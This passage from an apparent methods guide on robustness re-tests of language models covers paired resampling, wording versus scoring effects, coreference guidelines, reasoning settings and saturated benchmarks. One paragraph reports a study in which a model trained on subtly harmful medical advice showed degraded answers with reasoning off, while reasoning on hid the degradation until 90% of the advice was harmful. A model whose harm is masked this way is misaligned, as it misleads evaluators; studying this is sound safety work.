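The experimenter can get the right interval without knowing the arrangement by resampling whole pairs. A program draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps each pair's four results (two twins in two wordings) together. It calculates the drop in this new sample and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the drops form the interval.

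The same rule applies to test items that share a source. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and resampled whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Sun and Emami's 3,691 rewrites of 14 sentences would form only 14 groups, too few for a trustworthy interval. Miller found that grouping the translations of each question made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a mathematics test that has the same questions in ten languages.

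For whole-document coreference, the independent unit is usually the document. CoNLL F1 is not an average over separate items, so McNemar's test does not apply. The significance test has to resample whole documents, keep both systems' outputs for each document together, and recalculate both F1 scores for every sample.

### Separating factors that usually change together

**Wording and scoring.** *WinoWhat* moved the blank to the end of the sentence, which also forced a change of scoring rule. Two additional tests could separate the effects of wording and scoring. The first would present both wordings in the same multiple-choice format and show each item in both answer orders, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. The second would use a new wording that keeps the blank in the middle, so that the original scoring rule still works.

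Suppose a model loses eight points in the original design. If it loses only one point in each of the two additional tests, the scoring rule probably caused most of the loss. If it loses eight points in the multiple-choice test and one point when the blank stays in place, the position of the blank is the more likely cause. The multiple-choice test also needs some easy items. Without them, a small model may score near chance on every question, and the test cannot show a drop.

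Separating the effects of genre and guidelines takes two experiments. The first varies the genre and keeps the guidelines fixed. For example, an experimenter can train one copy of a system on all the GUM genres except fiction, train a second copy on the same amount of text with some fiction included, and compare their scores on new stories. Agreement between human annotators on the same stories would show whether fiction is simply harder.

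The other experiment keeps the texts fixed and varies the guidelines. With GUM and OntoGUM, the experimenter can train one copy of a system on each and score both copies against both sets of annotations:

| | Scored against GUM | Scored against OntoGUM |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on GUM** | Same rules | Different rules |
| **Trained on OntoGUM** | Different rules | Same rules |

The drop caused by mismatched rules is the average score in the "same rules" cells minus the average in the other two. If this came to 12 points, a 15-point drop on a new corpus with similar differences in its rules would be weak evidence that the model handles the genre poorly. The effects of rules and genre may not simply add up, because a mismatch in the rule for generic nouns will lower scores more in a genre with many of them. But the experiment would directly test what Porada and colleagues could show only as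 a correlation across corpora.

To separate errors in finding mentions from errors in linking them, the experimenter can run each system once on the raw text and once with the correct mentions supplied, as Gatti and colleagues did for their link scores. If a drop on a new corpus disappears when the system gets the correct mentions, linking did not cause the drop.

However, the list of correct mentions can reveal part of the answer. OntoNotes leaves out singletons, so every phrase on its list corefers with at least one other. Adding other noun phrases from the text to the list would make the test fairer.

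**Design and language model.** Retraining competing systems on one language model separates these, provided that each system also gets suitable training settings.

### Reasoning models

Whether a model reasons before it answers is another setting to control. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it on other questions. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew, but with reasoning on, they looked no worse than after training on correct advice until that share reached 90%.

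That experiment was about safety, but reasoning could hide sensitivity to wording in the same way. A model might answer both versions of a Winograd problem correctly when it reasons first, but answer them differently when it doesn't. The experimenter should test with reasoning on and off where the model allows it, and limit any conclusion to the settings tested.

Limits on the length of reasoning can also bias the comparison. If the new version is longer or more awkward, the model may reach the limit before it answers, and the scoring program will mark the item wrong. Reporting the number of unfinished answers for each version shows how often this happens. Repeated runs are especially important for reasoning models, because Kübler and colleagues cite work in which the accuracy of such models varied by up to nine points between set-ups that should have been equivalent.

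### Scores near the ceiling

Strong models now get nearly everything right on many older tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its best models score near the highest level reached and too close together to tell apart statistically. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Their formula treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, so the count would be lower with ordinary standard errors.

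*SimGuide* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan for users with different preferences, compared five pairs of methods using the same test on two models. The test could distinguish all five pairs when the methods ran on Llama 3.3 70B, but only two when they ran on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A saturated benchmark can still be useful for a re-test because a high score leaves room for a drop, but the remaining errors deserve a closer look. On the 195 Winograd problems that Vendrow and colleagues kept out of the full 200, models available in January 2025 made between 3 and 39 errors. Faulty problems had caused only about 10% of the errors on the full set, so most of the remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. In one problem, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Several models answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee.

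Even when a model's answers almost never change, the number of items limits what the re-test can show. With fewer than six changed answers, an exact test cannot be significant at the 5% level, and six are enough only if they all change in the same direction. If none of 400 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.7%.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that researchers can worry less about robustness as scores rise. They tested nine models on six datasets with 24 variations in wording, examples and settings. On the film review dataset, the models scored 95% to 97% and gave the same answer under all 24 variations on 81% to 94% of the items. If errors had occurred at random, that share would have been 33% to 54%.

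Random errors are too weak a baseline for comparison, because errors tend to fall on the same hard items each time, which alone makes answers more consistent. Stability is still worth measuring, because two models in the study differed by only one point in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions but gave consistent answers on 78% and 56% of the items.

### What each result allows

The conclusions in this table assume that people have checked both versions of each item and that the statistics respect pairs, twins and documents.

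| Result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls, answers change more than on repeat runs, and people do as well as before | The system relied partly on features that the change removed, for this kind of item |
| Accuracy stays the same, but answers change more than on repeat runs | The average score is dependable, but individual answers depend on the wording |
| Answers change no more than on repeat runs | The test found no effect of the change; the size of the test limits how small an effect it could have found |
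| Accuracy falls for people about as much as for the system | The new items may be harder or less clear; the drop is not evidence of a weakness specific to the system |
| No significant drop, but the interval includes drops large enough to matter | None yet; the test needs more items or more repeats |
| The whole interval lies below the limit set in advance | Any loss of accuracy from this change is too small to matter for the claim |
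| Accuracy falls on one type of item, and the difference between types is significant | The weakness is greater for that type than for the others |
| Accuracy falls only when the scoring rule changes | The two rules measure different things; the drop is not evidence about wording |
| The score falls in a new genre under the same guidelines, and human annotators agree as well as before | The system has trouble with the genre |
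| The score falls on the same texts under different guidelines | The system learned one set of rules; the drop is not evidence that it misread the text |
| The drop disappears when the system gets the correct mentions | The system can link these mentions but fails to find them or follows other rules about what to mark |
| Accuracy falls with reasoning off but not with reasoning on | The system can handle the change when it reasons, but its quick answers are less reliable |
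| Both versions score near 100% | The system handles these items; distinguishing it from other strong systems takes harder items or many more of them |
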